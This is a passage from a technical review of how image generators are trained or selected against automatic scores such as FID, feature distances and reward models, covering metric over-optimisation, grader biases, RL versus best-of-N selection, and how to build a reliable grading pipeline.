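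In 1,000 steps the DINOv2 ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.01, practically the score of real photographs. Some pictures became very convincing, including a lizard that the group describes as hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had an implausible layout of keys. A set of pictures can therefore reach the photographs' score under DINOv2 while some of them are plainly wrong. How common such faults are is unclear, because the researchers chose which examples to present.

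### Over-optimising on purpose

Yang and colleagues also tested how far they could improve scores based on Inception-v3. They optimised the Inception Score (Salimans et al., 2016) as well as FID. The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 assigns each picture confidently to one class and the pictures together cover many classes. It can't exceed the number of classes, which is 1,000 here, and real validation photographs score 232.

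The group trained the small pMF generator at 100 times the usual learning rate. Its Inception Score improved from 255 to 660 and its FID from 3.31 to 2.09. But its FDr6 worsened from 13.70 to 50.66, and its pictures have obvious artifacts and unnatural colours.

Nobody would train a generator this way by accident, so the run is little evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the group came across milder cases during early experiments, where the images were poor despite FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900. An Inception Score far above that of real photographs is therefore a warning sign, even if the FID looks good.

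### What people were asked to compare

Human judgment is needed to tell whether FD-loss makes pictures better, and the study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes partly answers that question. Besides the comparisons with photographs, participants compared three generators trained with FD-loss, one each from the pMF, iMF and JiT families, with the same generators before that training. Both versions of each generator used the same random noise, so their grids of pictures were directly comparable. Participants preferred the FD-loss version in all three families.

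All three trained generators had used SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together. The study therefore supports training on several extractors at once, but it didn't collect votes on a generator trained on Inception-v3 alone. The paper's claim that the generator with the lowest FID doesn't make the best pictures is based on the researchers' own inspection of samples and on measurements with the other extractors. The researchers say that training on Inception-v3 did make the pictures better than the base generator's, but that pictures from the generator with an FID of 0.81 didn't look better than those from some others with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5.

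The claim is plausible and would be easy to test. The same voting page could show grids from the Inception-trained and the SigLIP2-trained pMF side by side. About 400 votes would measure the preference to within 5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few people cast most of the votes.

### Fréchet hacking and a trainable extractor

*AdvFD* gives the clearest measurement of one score improving during training while another gets worse. The generator was the smallest JiT, trained with FD-loss on Inception-v3. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its ratio under Inception-v3 fell by 29.4%, while its ratio under CLIP rose by 8.5%. The paper's main experiments last 125,000 steps, so this happened well before an ordinary run would end. The paper calls the effect Fréchet hacking and describes the earlier added-noise test, where a visible pattern lowered FID, as a simpler case of the same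 weakness.

The paper blames the fact that the extractor is frozen. If a fault doesn't affect the features at the start of training, it won't affect them later either, so nothing ever pushes the generator to remove it. AdvFD keeps the three frozen extractors and adds a copy of Inception-v3 that goes on learning. Training alternates between two kinds of step:

- **Generator step.** The generator changes its weights to lower the distances under the frozen extractors and, with a smaller weight, the distance under the trainable copy.
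- **Extractor step.** After every second generator step, the copy changes its weights to raise the distance between real and generated pictures.

If the generator leaves a faint grid in its pictures, for example, the copy can become more sensitive to grids, and training then pushes the generator to remove it. This resembles a GAN, except that a discriminator scores each picture, while the copy supplies features and the usual Fréchet formula compares the two sets.

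A trainable extractor can increase the Fréchet distance just by scaling up its features, without detecting any new difference between real and generated pictures. Multiplying all the features by *c* multiplies the distance by *c*². Suppose one feature has a mean of 3 in real pictures and 5 in generated ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The distance is (5 − 3)² = 4. Multiplying the feature by 10 changes the means to 30 and 50 and the distance to 400.

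Whitening removes this option. Before calculating the distance, the program subtracts the real mean from every feature vector and multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the real covariance matrix:

whitened features = (features − m(real)) × (C(real) + 0.001 *I*)^(−½)

*I* is the identity matrix, and the small added term prevents division by values close to zero. In the example, whitening subtracts the real mean and divides by the real standard deviation. The generated mean becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1 before the multiplication and (50 − 30)/20 = 1 after it, so the distance is 1 in both cases. The copy can now raise the distance only by finding features on which the two sets differ by more than the normal variation among real pictures.

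Leaving out the whitening made the results much worse. The smallest JiT ended with an FID of 10.69 and an FDr6 of 58.50, compared with 0.79 and 3.92 with whitening. The size of the copy's features also grew by several orders of magnitude.

### Results on extractors left out of training

To check for hacking, the *AdvFD* paper averages the ratios under ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which supplied a training target. For the large JiT, this average fell from 5.46 with FD-loss to 3.20 with AdvFD. It fell by 29% to 41% across the three JiT sizes, but by only 6% to 7% across the three pMF sizes. Perhaps JiT improves more because it has to learn one-step generation from scratch, and so can develop more faults that the frozen extractors miss.

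Two control runs help explain the gain. With the copy of Inception-v3 added but frozen, the smallest JiT had an FDr6 of 11.02, worse than the 5.53 it reached with plain FD-loss. The benefit therefore comes from training the copy, not from having a fourth extractor. Running plain FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time, didn't help either. FID itself rose from 1.00 to 1.71, which points to unstable training, not hacking.

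The paper uses these same three extractors to choose the weight for the trainable copy, trying four values on the smallest JiT and keeping the one with the best average. This mild selection could hardly produce a 41% fall, but it makes the figures slightly optimistic. A more serious gap is that the paper reports no human ratings. Its sample pictures have cleaner textures and fewer artifacts than those from FD-loss, but the reader has to trust that they are typical.

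Zhang and colleagues' method, MGFlow, keeps the extractors frozen but describes the features with several Gaussians instead of one, so a generator can no longer minimize the loss by matching only the overall mean and covariance. The table compares the three methods, all trained with SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE as the extractors. "Others" is the average ratio under ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, and the MGFlow columns show whichever of its two versions has the better "Others" average.

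| Generator | FD-loss, FID | FD-loss, others | AdvFD, FID | AdvFD, others | MGFlow, FID | MGFlow, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 8.45 | 0.79 | 6.03 | 1.28 | 5.70 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 5.46 | 0.73 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 2.96 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 4.44 | 0.72 | 2.93 | 0.94 | 2.57 |
| pMF-B | 0.85 | 4.49 | 0.81 | 4.22 | 1.56 | 3.76 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 1.16 | 2.24 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.74 | 2.50 | 1.1 | 1.88 |

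In all six rows, MGFlow has the worst FID but the best average under the other extractors. At this level, a lower FID no longer indicates that a generator's images are closer to real pictures when measured with other networks.

A better distance formula doesn't make up for training on only one extractor. When Zhang's group trained the small pMF on Inception-v3 alone for a short run, replacing the single Gaussian with mixtures lowered FDr6 from about 13 to about 11. When Yang's group added SigLIP2 and MAE to Inception-v3, FDr6 fell from 10.81 to 4.20.

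### Ten extractors and a preference model

Feng and colleagues used the widest set of extractors, training on ten at once. Their method gives the most weight to the extractor under which the generated images are currently furthest from real ones, and none to an extractor whose distance has already reached the level of real photographs. This stops the generator from lowering its loss on extractors where it is already good enough. Starting from the large pMF trained with FD-loss, the method lowered the average ratio over 14 extractors from 2.05 to 1.30. For the four extractors not used in its training, the average fell from 1.98 to 1.54. However, the ratio under Inception-v3 rose from 0.67 to 1.27.

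As a check outside the feature distances, the group used PickScore, which scored the new pictures higher in 71.2% of matched pairs. This supports the method, since PickScore had no role in this training. But PickScore also scored the generated pictures above real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, whereas the photographs are still better by the group's own distance. PickScore was trained on people's choices between generated pictures, so its scores may depend more on polish than on realism. The group takes the agreement between PickScore and its distance as a sign that the distance reflects human preference, but this is weak evidence, given that PickScore tends to score generated pictures above photographs.

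The check is weaker still for text prompts. Feng's group turned FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image generator, into a one-step version that scored 0.826 on GenEval, up from the original's 0.794. MGFlow raised the score to 0.900. Feng's group generated its reference pictures with the four-step model and selected them using PickScore and GenEval's object detector. Zhang and colleagues followed the same general protocol and also added GenEval pictures to their reference set. A generator trained to match pictures that were selected with a grader should score well on that grader, so these scores aren't independent evidence of quality.

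### Better pictures and a weaker score

Feature distances can be useful training goals, and lowering them can do more than exploit the extractors' blind spots. People preferred the trained generators to the originals, and CLIP distances fell by more than half in some runs even though CLIP was not used in training. After training, JiT could also do in one pass what had taken 200.

Once a generator has been trained to lower FID, its score can't be read as before, because a low value mainly shows that the training worked. After this training, the large pMF beats real photographs on FID, but it lost to them in the human study.

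Both effects can occur in the same run. At first, the easiest way to lower the distance is to remove faults that the extractor registers, and people notice many of those too. As these faults disappear, more of the remaining reduction has to come from differences that people don't notice or don't care about. How soon this happens seems to depend on the generator. The published figures for FD-loss on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE allow a rough comparison between a run of 50 passes through ImageNet and one of 100:

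| Generator | Trained extractors, 50 passes | Trained extractors, 100 passes | Others, 50 passes | Others, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.29 | 2.51 | 5.10 | 4.49 |
| JiT-L | 1.43 | 1.02 | 5.15 | 5.46 |

For pMF-B, the longer run lowered both averages. For JiT-L, it lowered the average under the extractors used in training by 29% but raised the average under the other extractors by 6%. *AdvFD* measured a similar split with Inception-v3 alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 6% rise may be partly due to chance. FID improved for both models, from 0.94 to 0.85 for pMF-B and from 0.85 to 0.77 for JiT-L, so it did not reflect JiT-L's worse average under the other extractors.

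## Optimising images against a per-image grader

Unlike FID, a per-image grader can score a single image, so a developer can start optimising for its score immediately. A grader used this way is called a reward model, and its score is called the reward.

### Three ways to raise a score

The mildest form of optimisation is best-of-N selection, in which the generator makes N pictures for a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. All candidates are ordinary outputs of an unchanged generator. If N is 16, the winner is one of 16 draws, so selection can make a picture at most 16 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

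A stronger method is to adjust the starting noise. If the grader's weights are public, a program can calculate how a small change to each noise value would affect the score. It then changes the noise to raise the score, generates the picture again and repeats. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this 50 times per picture in *MIRA*. They point out that it can reach rare high-scoring pictures that best-of-N would probably miss. The generator doesn't change, so the process starts afresh for each prompt.

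Training changes the generator's weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), the generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes pictures like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works even if the grader only passes or fails each picture. Direct-gradient training backpropagates the score through the grader and the last generation steps to the generator's weights, so the grader must be differentiable. The adversarial attacks on quality scores also use the grader's gradients.

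### What selection can gain

A simple model shows how much of a higher score is real. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 gains 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5 units of score. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this gain on average. Quality therefore improves by about 1.25 units, and the other 1.25 is luck with the grader.

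More generally, picking the highest-scoring of 16 images improves quality by 1.77 standard deviations times the correlation between score and quality. That correlation is 0.71 here. With a perfect grader, the gain would be the full 1.77 standard deviations. ImageReward's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.39 in the comparison by Marjit and colleagues. If that figure held among images for one prompt, best-of-16 would improve quality by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

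In this model, larger searches raise quality slowly, and by half as much as they raise the score. With 1,000 candidates, the score gains 4.6 units and quality gains 2.3.

That reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes huge errors very rare. Suppose instead that 1% of pictures get a top score whatever their quality. A set of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one of them, and a set of 256 has a 92% chance. Most of the top-scoring pictures from sets of 256 would then be these mis-scored ones, so the quality of the selected pictures would fall back towards the average.

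Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, looked for such a decline using a vision-language model to pick the pictures, and found little. Over all prompts, the share of correct pictures was still rising at 32 candidates. On hard prompts, it rose up to about 120 candidates and then levelled off. It peaked earlier, at 20 candidates, only on prompts with objects outside the usual benchmark list, and had fallen just 0.6 points by 32.

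### Why training can do worse

In the selection model, the distribution of the grader's errors doesn't depend on the number of candidates, because every candidate comes from the same generator. Training changes the generator and can make it produce images unlike any used to test the grader. A grading error that was rare or harmless before training can then affect every image.

Suppose training produces garish colours, which add 3 units of error to the score and lower quality by 1. The score rises by 2, so the selection model would predict a quality gain of 1, but quality has fallen by 1. This is over-optimisation, which papers on reward models usually call reward hacking.

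Adjusting the noise can be enough to remove the prompt's subject from the image. When Zhai and colleagues asked for a picture of a fly and used an earlier method, DNO, to raise an aesthetic score, the result scored well but contained no fly. The aesthetic score depends only on the image, so it didn't penalise the missing fly. In a stress test that rewarded darkness, DNO produced an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt.

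The grader may also measure something real but too narrow. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP similarity alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and a second measure of fit to the prompt by 6.2%. But two preference scores had fallen, HPS by 2.8% and another called HP by 4.4%.

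Optimising against a grader can look safe over a short run but cause faults over a longer one. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator directly on their own preference model and tracked PickScore as a held-out check. Both scores rose over 150 steps, but the researchers report that much longer optimisation can insert objects the prompt doesn't call for or make the style drift. The preference model works on the generator's compressed version of an image instead of its pixels, and they suspect it underweights some pixel-level faults.

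### Which rewards produced which faults

The most systematic comparison comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They used RL to train Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate pictures, for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards:

- **HPS, a preference model.** The pictures got vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then became oversaturated and unrealistic. Scores for getting the right objects fell, and shortly after 1,200 steps the measurements began to collapse.
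- **Grounding DINO, an object detector.** Scenes became simpler, with the requested objects in the middle. Fit to the prompt improved, while preference and aesthetic scores fell.
- **ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge fit to the prompt.** The effects resembled those of the detector.
- **HPS and the detector together.** Progress was steadier and more moderate, but the colours were still oversaturated.

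All four runs also produced pictures with broken structure, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the group collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and a visibly faulty one for the same prompt. The table shows each grader's accuracy, which is how often it scored the clean one higher, with ties counted as half.

| Grader | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
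|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector and ORM mostly gave both pictures the same score, and HPS did little better than chance. Training on these scores therefore barely penalised broken structure.

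The last row shows the group's remedy, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The group changed only the wording of the question, using a program that repeatedly rewrote it based on the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures and kept the versions that worked best. The 80% may be too high for other generators, whose faults can look different.

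The next table shows how GPT-4o rated the realism of the trained generators on the WISE benchmark, where higher is better. T2I-R1 is an existing training method that combines four rewards.

| Reward in training | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
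| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

For the larger model, training on HPS alone lowered realism below that of the untrained generator. Combining HPS with the detector gave better realism than either alone at both model sizes. HPS with ArtifactReward beat every combination that lacked ArtifactReward, including T2I-R1's four rewards. Adding one grader that detects a fault HPS misses seems to help more than adding several that don't detect it.

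Adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered the smaller model's aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. A larger concern is that GPT-4o is a vision-language model, like the one behind ArtifactReward, so their ratings of realism may agree with each other but not with people's. The paper's other benchmark also relies on automatic judges. The sample pictures do look better, but only human ratings could show how much of the gain people would notice.

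### How many samples one trained picture is worth

RL takes a lot of compute once, while best-of-N adds compute to every picture. To compare them, Bhatnagar defines an exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N from the original generator is correct as often as a single picture from the RL-trained one. The original is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained version is a public model made with Flow-GRPO, an RL method. Its training used GenEval's detector as the reward and raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

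The test has 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 contain harder combinations of objects that the reward can recognise, and 140 contain everyday objects that it can't. A picture counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it. One judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each part of the prompt. The other applied GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector not used in the training. The main picker was a third model, InternVL3.5-8B, which answered a single yes-or-no question about each picture.

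| Method | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| Original, one picture | 41.2% |
| Original, best of 16 by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Original, best of 16 by CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| Original, best of 16 by InternVL3.5-8B | 58.8% |
| Original, best of 16 by a perfect picker | 75.6% |
| RL, one picture | 68.0% |
| RL, best of 16 by InternVL3.5-8B | 77.8% |

A perfect picker, which would use the judges' own verdicts and doesn't exist in practice, would need 7.5 pictures from the original generator to match one RL picture (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). With InternVL3.5-8B as the picker, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind RL (5.7 to 12.8), and choosing from 32 pictures instead of 16 gained only 1.5 points. This comparison was the study's main test and was planned before the first test picture was made.

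The pickers missed much of the possible gain. Picking with PickScore gained 5 points over a single picture, while perfect picking would have gained 34. The GenEval reward itself was a worse picker than InternVL3.5-8B on the prompts it could score, at 43.2% against 46.0%. A search that used the same 16 pictures to try variations of the best noise so far gained 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

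### What people saw

Three non-authors provided 6,371 labels without knowing which model had made each picture. They confirmed that RL beat best-of-16, but by a smaller margin than under the automatic judges. The table shows the share of correct picks from the original generator minus the share of correct single RL pictures, in percentage points, so a negative number means RL was better.

| Human check | Who picked, from how many | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
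|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | InternVL3.5-8B, 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Second | InternVL3.5-8B, 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Second | InternVL3.5-38B, 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Third | perfect picker, 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Third | perfect picker, 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| Third | a person, 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

Bhatnagar added the first check after the two automatic judges disagreed. The second check repeated the first on newly drawn pictures, under a plan fixed beforehand. Its interval for the 8B picker, −11.1 to −2.0, excludes zero. The checks are not fully independent, because they share prompts and stored pictures, and the same two people made nearly all the labels.

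The overall average combines two very different results. On prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, RL was at least 34 points ahead, whoever picked the images. On the other prompts, the original generator did as well or better. In the last row, a person looked through up to eight pictures from the original generator for a correct one. For position prompts, the person found one 51.9% of the time, while a single RL picture was correct 92.4% of the time. That row is weaker evidence than the others, because seeing a prompt's pictures in sequence may have made the person judge the original generator more generously.

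The original generator rarely draws the right layout, so a method that picks the best of several images has few correct ones to choose from. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the RL-trained generator solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and the original solved three that the RL-trained one did not. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of the 20, but never "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". RL also affects the early steps, when the layout forms. On 33 prompts where RL helped a lot, using the trained model for only the first 8 of 40 steps kept 89% of the gain.

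People also saw the improvement, so training on this reward did more than exploit the detector. But they judged only whether a picture matched its prompt, not whether it looked natural. RL and best-of-16 pictures had about the same Aesthetic Score, roughly 5.4 out of 10. This is weak evidence that RL didn't break the structure of the pictures, because the same score was higher for the faulty picture in most of the pairs that Hong and colleagues collected.

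The choice also depends on the number of prompts. On one A100 graphics card, best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, while the RL model takes 1.75 seconds to generate one picture. The time saved offsets each 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts, and the Flow-GRPO model needed about 2,000 GPU-hours. Selection is simpler for smaller jobs or those without position prompts. It is also attractive when a reliable picker is available. On prompts for written words, selection with a text-recognition program needed 5.6 pictures per prompt to match RL, as scored by a vision-language judge.

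### Judges that favour one side

The automatic judges disagreed because each made different errors on the two kinds of pictures. The table uses the pictures from the first human check. In the last two columns, the first number is for best-of-16 and the second is for RL.

| Judge | Best-of-16 minus RL | Correct pictures passed | Wrong pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | – | – |
| OWLv2 detector with rules | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
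| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5 | 90.7% / 94.4% | 33.1% / 14.6% |
| Idefics3-8B | −3.8 | 86.4% / 92.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |

The detector rejected more of the correct best-of-16 pictures than of the correct RL pictures, mostly on prompts with colours. It identified colours with the same CLIP classifier as the reward, so Bhatnagar replaced that part with SigLIP, which the reward didn't use. On colour prompts, the modified detector still passed only 67.5% of the correct best-of-16 pictures, compared with 88.1% of the correct RL pictures.

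Suppose a selection system and an RL system are each correct 70% of the time. Ignoring wrong images that pass, the judge would score the selection system at 0.70 × 67.5%, or 47.3%, and the RL system at 0.70 × 88.1%, or 61.7%, a gap of about 14 points between two equally good systems. In the second human check, the pass rates were 69.7% and 82.3%, which would make the false gap about 9 points. Its size is uncertain, but it favours RL in both checks.

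A judge that checks images in the same way as the reward can be biased even if none of its networks were used in training. RL may have learned to produce colours that any such judge can easily name.

The vision-language judges erred in the other direction. A similar model had chosen each best-of-16 picture over 15 others, so the wrong picks tended to contain mistakes that such models miss. If both systems are correct 70% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B's false passes alone give selection an advantage of 4.8 points, or 0.30 × (34.7 − 18.8). Idefics3-8B comes from a different family and Qwen3-VL-32B is four times as large, yet both passed about a third of the wrong picks.

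Averaged over the first two human checks, the detector overstated RL's lead by 4.5 points and Qwen3-VL-8B understated it by 8.0. The same split appeared with another generator, FLUX.1-dev, where RL led by 8.1 points when a picture counted only if it passed both judges, but trailed by 0.3 when it had to pass only Qwen3-VL-8B. Nobody has labelled the FLUX.1-dev pictures by hand, so the true gap is unknown.

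### Penalties for leaving the original model

A common safeguard subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained generator moves away from the original. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained, original)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained generator's distribution of pictures has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best solution multiplies the probability of each picture by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. With a pass-or-fail reward, the odds of a correct picture rise by the same factor, e^(1/β), for every prompt, and no picture becomes more likely by more than that factor. With a factor of 6, a prompt that succeeds 10% of the time would succeed 40% of the time.

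The Flow-GRPO model used a small penalty of this kind, and its odds did rise about sixfold on average. They rose more on prompts where the original generator was weak, so real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. A public run without the penalty was correct on 58.1% of prompts, compared with 68.5% for the main model on the same seeds. The gap was largest on prompts that don't specify a position. Bhatnagar treats this only as an observation, because the two runs may differ in other ways, such as length.

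The penalty did not preserve variety. The Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains, fell from 4.9 before training to 3.1 afterwards for 32 pictures generated from one prompt. A per-image reward scores each picture separately and so cannot detect repetition, which left the penalty as the only part of the objective that counteracted this decline.

The choice of what to penalise also matters. DNO limits how unusual the noise can become, but Zhai and colleagues show that a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. Their method instead penalises an estimate of how much the pictures themselves have changed. People preferred its results to DNO's in 80.3% of direct comparisons. This is good evidence for using such a penalty when adjusting noise, but the comparison doesn't test the penalty in training.

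### Early stopping and several rewards

Stopping early limits the damage if some measurement detects the problem in time. A held-out grader that misses the same flaws as the grader being optimised won't detect it. In the HPS run, stopping before 1,200 steps would have avoided the collapse, but it would probably not have removed the broken structure, because the ArtifactReward score didn't improve meaningfully at any stage under the existing rewards.

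Ba and colleagues also argue that early stopping does not remove one cause of the problem. The highest score a good picture can reach varies by prompt, but the usual training pushes all prompts towards one target. When that target is out of reach, the generator can get closer only by exploiting the grader. Their method generates 50 pictures per prompt beforehand and uses as targets the ones that no other picture beats on every reward.

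They compared it with ordinary weighted mixes of four rewards. The table shows the share of pictures that improved on all four scores and the share that got worse on all four, relative to the untrained generator.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted mix of four | 13.4% | 2.6% |
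| Ba and colleagues' method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The best mix reduced outright failures but improved no more pictures than HP alone, the most accurate of the four graders in the group's own test. Ten annotators preferred the new method to the untrained generator 76% of the time, to HP alone 61% of the time and to that mix 80% of the time. These results indirectly suggest that people liked the mix no better than the untrained generator. Mixing rewards is therefore weak protection by itself, and the ArtifactReward results suggest that it works best when one reward detects the fault that the others miss.

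### Changing the graders during training

The method by Ba and colleagues also changes its set of graders as it runs. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o checks new pictures for early signs of the faults typical of each reward. If it finds the faults of one reward, the method drops that reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. In a version of the method that used only the precomputed targets, adding this step raised the share of pictures that improved on all four scores from 7.4% to 14.9%.

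The remaining graders are still frozen, so this is evidence for removing a failing grader, not for retraining one. The closest test of retraining is AdvFD's trainable extractor, which improved results when measured with extractors not used in training, but its score compared distributions rather than grading individual images. The case for retraining per-image graders rests mainly on the reasoning that new human labels on the generator's latest images would cover the cases the old grader had never seen. Developers would still need a separate frozen grader to track progress.

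## Building a grading pipeline around an imperfect grader

People can't rate every picture a generator makes, so most teams will keep using automatic graders despite their errors. A careful pipeline limits the harm those errors do. Its steps, in order, are to define what the score stands for, choose the graders, keep some of them out of training and selection, check the scores against human ratings, decide when to check again, and report how the score was produced.

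### Defining what the score stands for

A usable definition names a question people could answer by looking at a picture. "Does it show everything in the prompt?" and "Does anyone in it have a malformed hand?" are specific enough, but "Is it good?" is too vague. The two specific questions probably need different graders.

Even a specific question needs rules for borderline cases. In Bhatnagar's comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection, two labellers disagreed about five of the 55 prompts they both checked, each time over how to judge a colour or a count. After they agreed on written rules, the number of prompts that only the original generator could solve rose from three to five.

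The mix of prompts can also decide the result. In that study's first human check, RL led by 5.5 points overall because of the one-fifth of prompts that asked for a position. If such prompts had made up 5% of the set, the two methods would have tied, and at 50% RL would have led by about 17 points. A team should therefore draw its test prompts from real use or something close to it. DiffusionDB, which Marjit and colleagues used to train their grader, contains 1.8 million prompts written by users.

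The definition must also specify the kind of number to be estimated, such as an average score or the share of acceptable images. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested language models as judges of workplace tasks. When scores were calibrated to give the right average rating, the estimated share of acceptable results was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating that share directly cut the pooled error to 0.1 points or less. A team that wants to know what share of its images is usable should therefore calibrate for that share, not for the average score.

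### Choosing graders by evidence from similar images

The best reason to choose a grader is that its scores matched human ratings on the same kind of image. DINOv2 features ranked generators of ImageNet and bedroom images much as people did, but their correlation with human ratings of portraits was not significant. A team that makes portraits would need its own human ratings before relying on DINOv2.

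A first test that takes less work is to run the grader on pictures with known answers. Before comparing any generators, Bhatnagar ran both automatic judges on real photographs of 70 candidate objects and kept an object only if each judge detected it in at least 80% of its photographs. Twelve objects had too few photographs and six failed, which left 52. The judges could count up to five objects but not six or seven, so the prompts were limited to five. These restrictions make the scores more trustworthy but narrow what they cover, since the test can't measure how a generator handles six objects.

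A single agreement figure also doesn't show which errors a grader makes. In the study by Elfatairy and colleagues, mPLUG accepted only 17.5% of the pictures that people had accepted. The study's own detector-based checker accepted 85.0% of them, and people agreed with 79.2% of its acceptances. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 82.0%, and people agreed with 84.1% of its acceptances. The checker is therefore slightly better for finding more of the usable pictures, and Qwen3-VL-32B is slightly better for keeping bad ones away from users.

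The test pictures should also be selected the same way as the pictures the team will grade. A vision-language judge that is accurate on random pictures may miss mistakes in pictures that a similar model has selected.

### Keeping some extractors out of training and selection

A held-out extractor helps because a generator that exploits a weakness in one network gains nothing from it when graded by a network without that weakness. If the distance between generated and real images falls under both extractors, the images have probably improved.

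The choice of held-out extractor can determine whether a generator appears to have improved or got worse. When Yang and colleagues trained the small pMF generator on SigLIP2 features, its distance fell by 53% under CLIP, a large improvement, but rose by 39% under ConvNeXt-v2.

Extractors trained on similar pictures or with similar goals tend to miss the same faults. After the same generator was trained on Inception-v3, its distance fell by 38% under MAE and 35% under ConvNeXt-v2, which both learned from ImageNet pictures. It fell by only 16% under SigLIP2 and 10% under CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures. The comparison covers one generator and can't separate the effect of the training pictures from that of the training goal, but it is still a good reason to hold out at least two extractors that differ in both. Even then, all of them may miss a fault that is small in the picture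 or disappears when the picture is resized.

A held-out extractor stops being held out once a team uses it to make choices. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a generator and keeps the one with the best held-out score. If chance variation in the scores has a standard deviation of 1%, the winner can be expected to score about 1.9% better than the average version, even though it is no better in reality. With 100 versions, the expected advantage rises to 2.5%.

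Scoring new images from the selected model corrects only for chance in which images were sampled. The model still carries the effects of a lucky training run and any flaws that happen to improve its score under the extractor. After many rounds of selection with a held-out extractor, the team has optimised for that extractor too, though more slowly than by training on it.

The usual remedy in machine learning is a three-way split, which here means using one group of extractors for training, a second for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a third only for the final result. The team should log each time it computes the final score, so that readers can tell how many attempts came before the reported one.

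The prompts used for tuning and testing also need to be separate. Bhatnagar chose the guidance setting on 87 development prompts, then fixed that setting, the picker, the number of candidates and the main statistical test in a time-stamped plan before generating any test images.

### Checking the score against people

People should rate a random sample of the current generator's pictures, including those the grader failed. Bhatnagar's plan included a quick check of 50 pictures that both judges had passed, and all 50 were correct. Even so, the true error rate among passed pictures could be up to about 6%. The check also couldn't find correct pictures that the judges had rejected, and these turned out to be a major source of bias in the detector's verdicts.

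Small samples also estimate the gap between two systems imprecisely. The human comparison in the same plan used only 80 prompts and put best-of-16 behind RL by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. The larger check on 398 prompts found the gap of 5.5 points.

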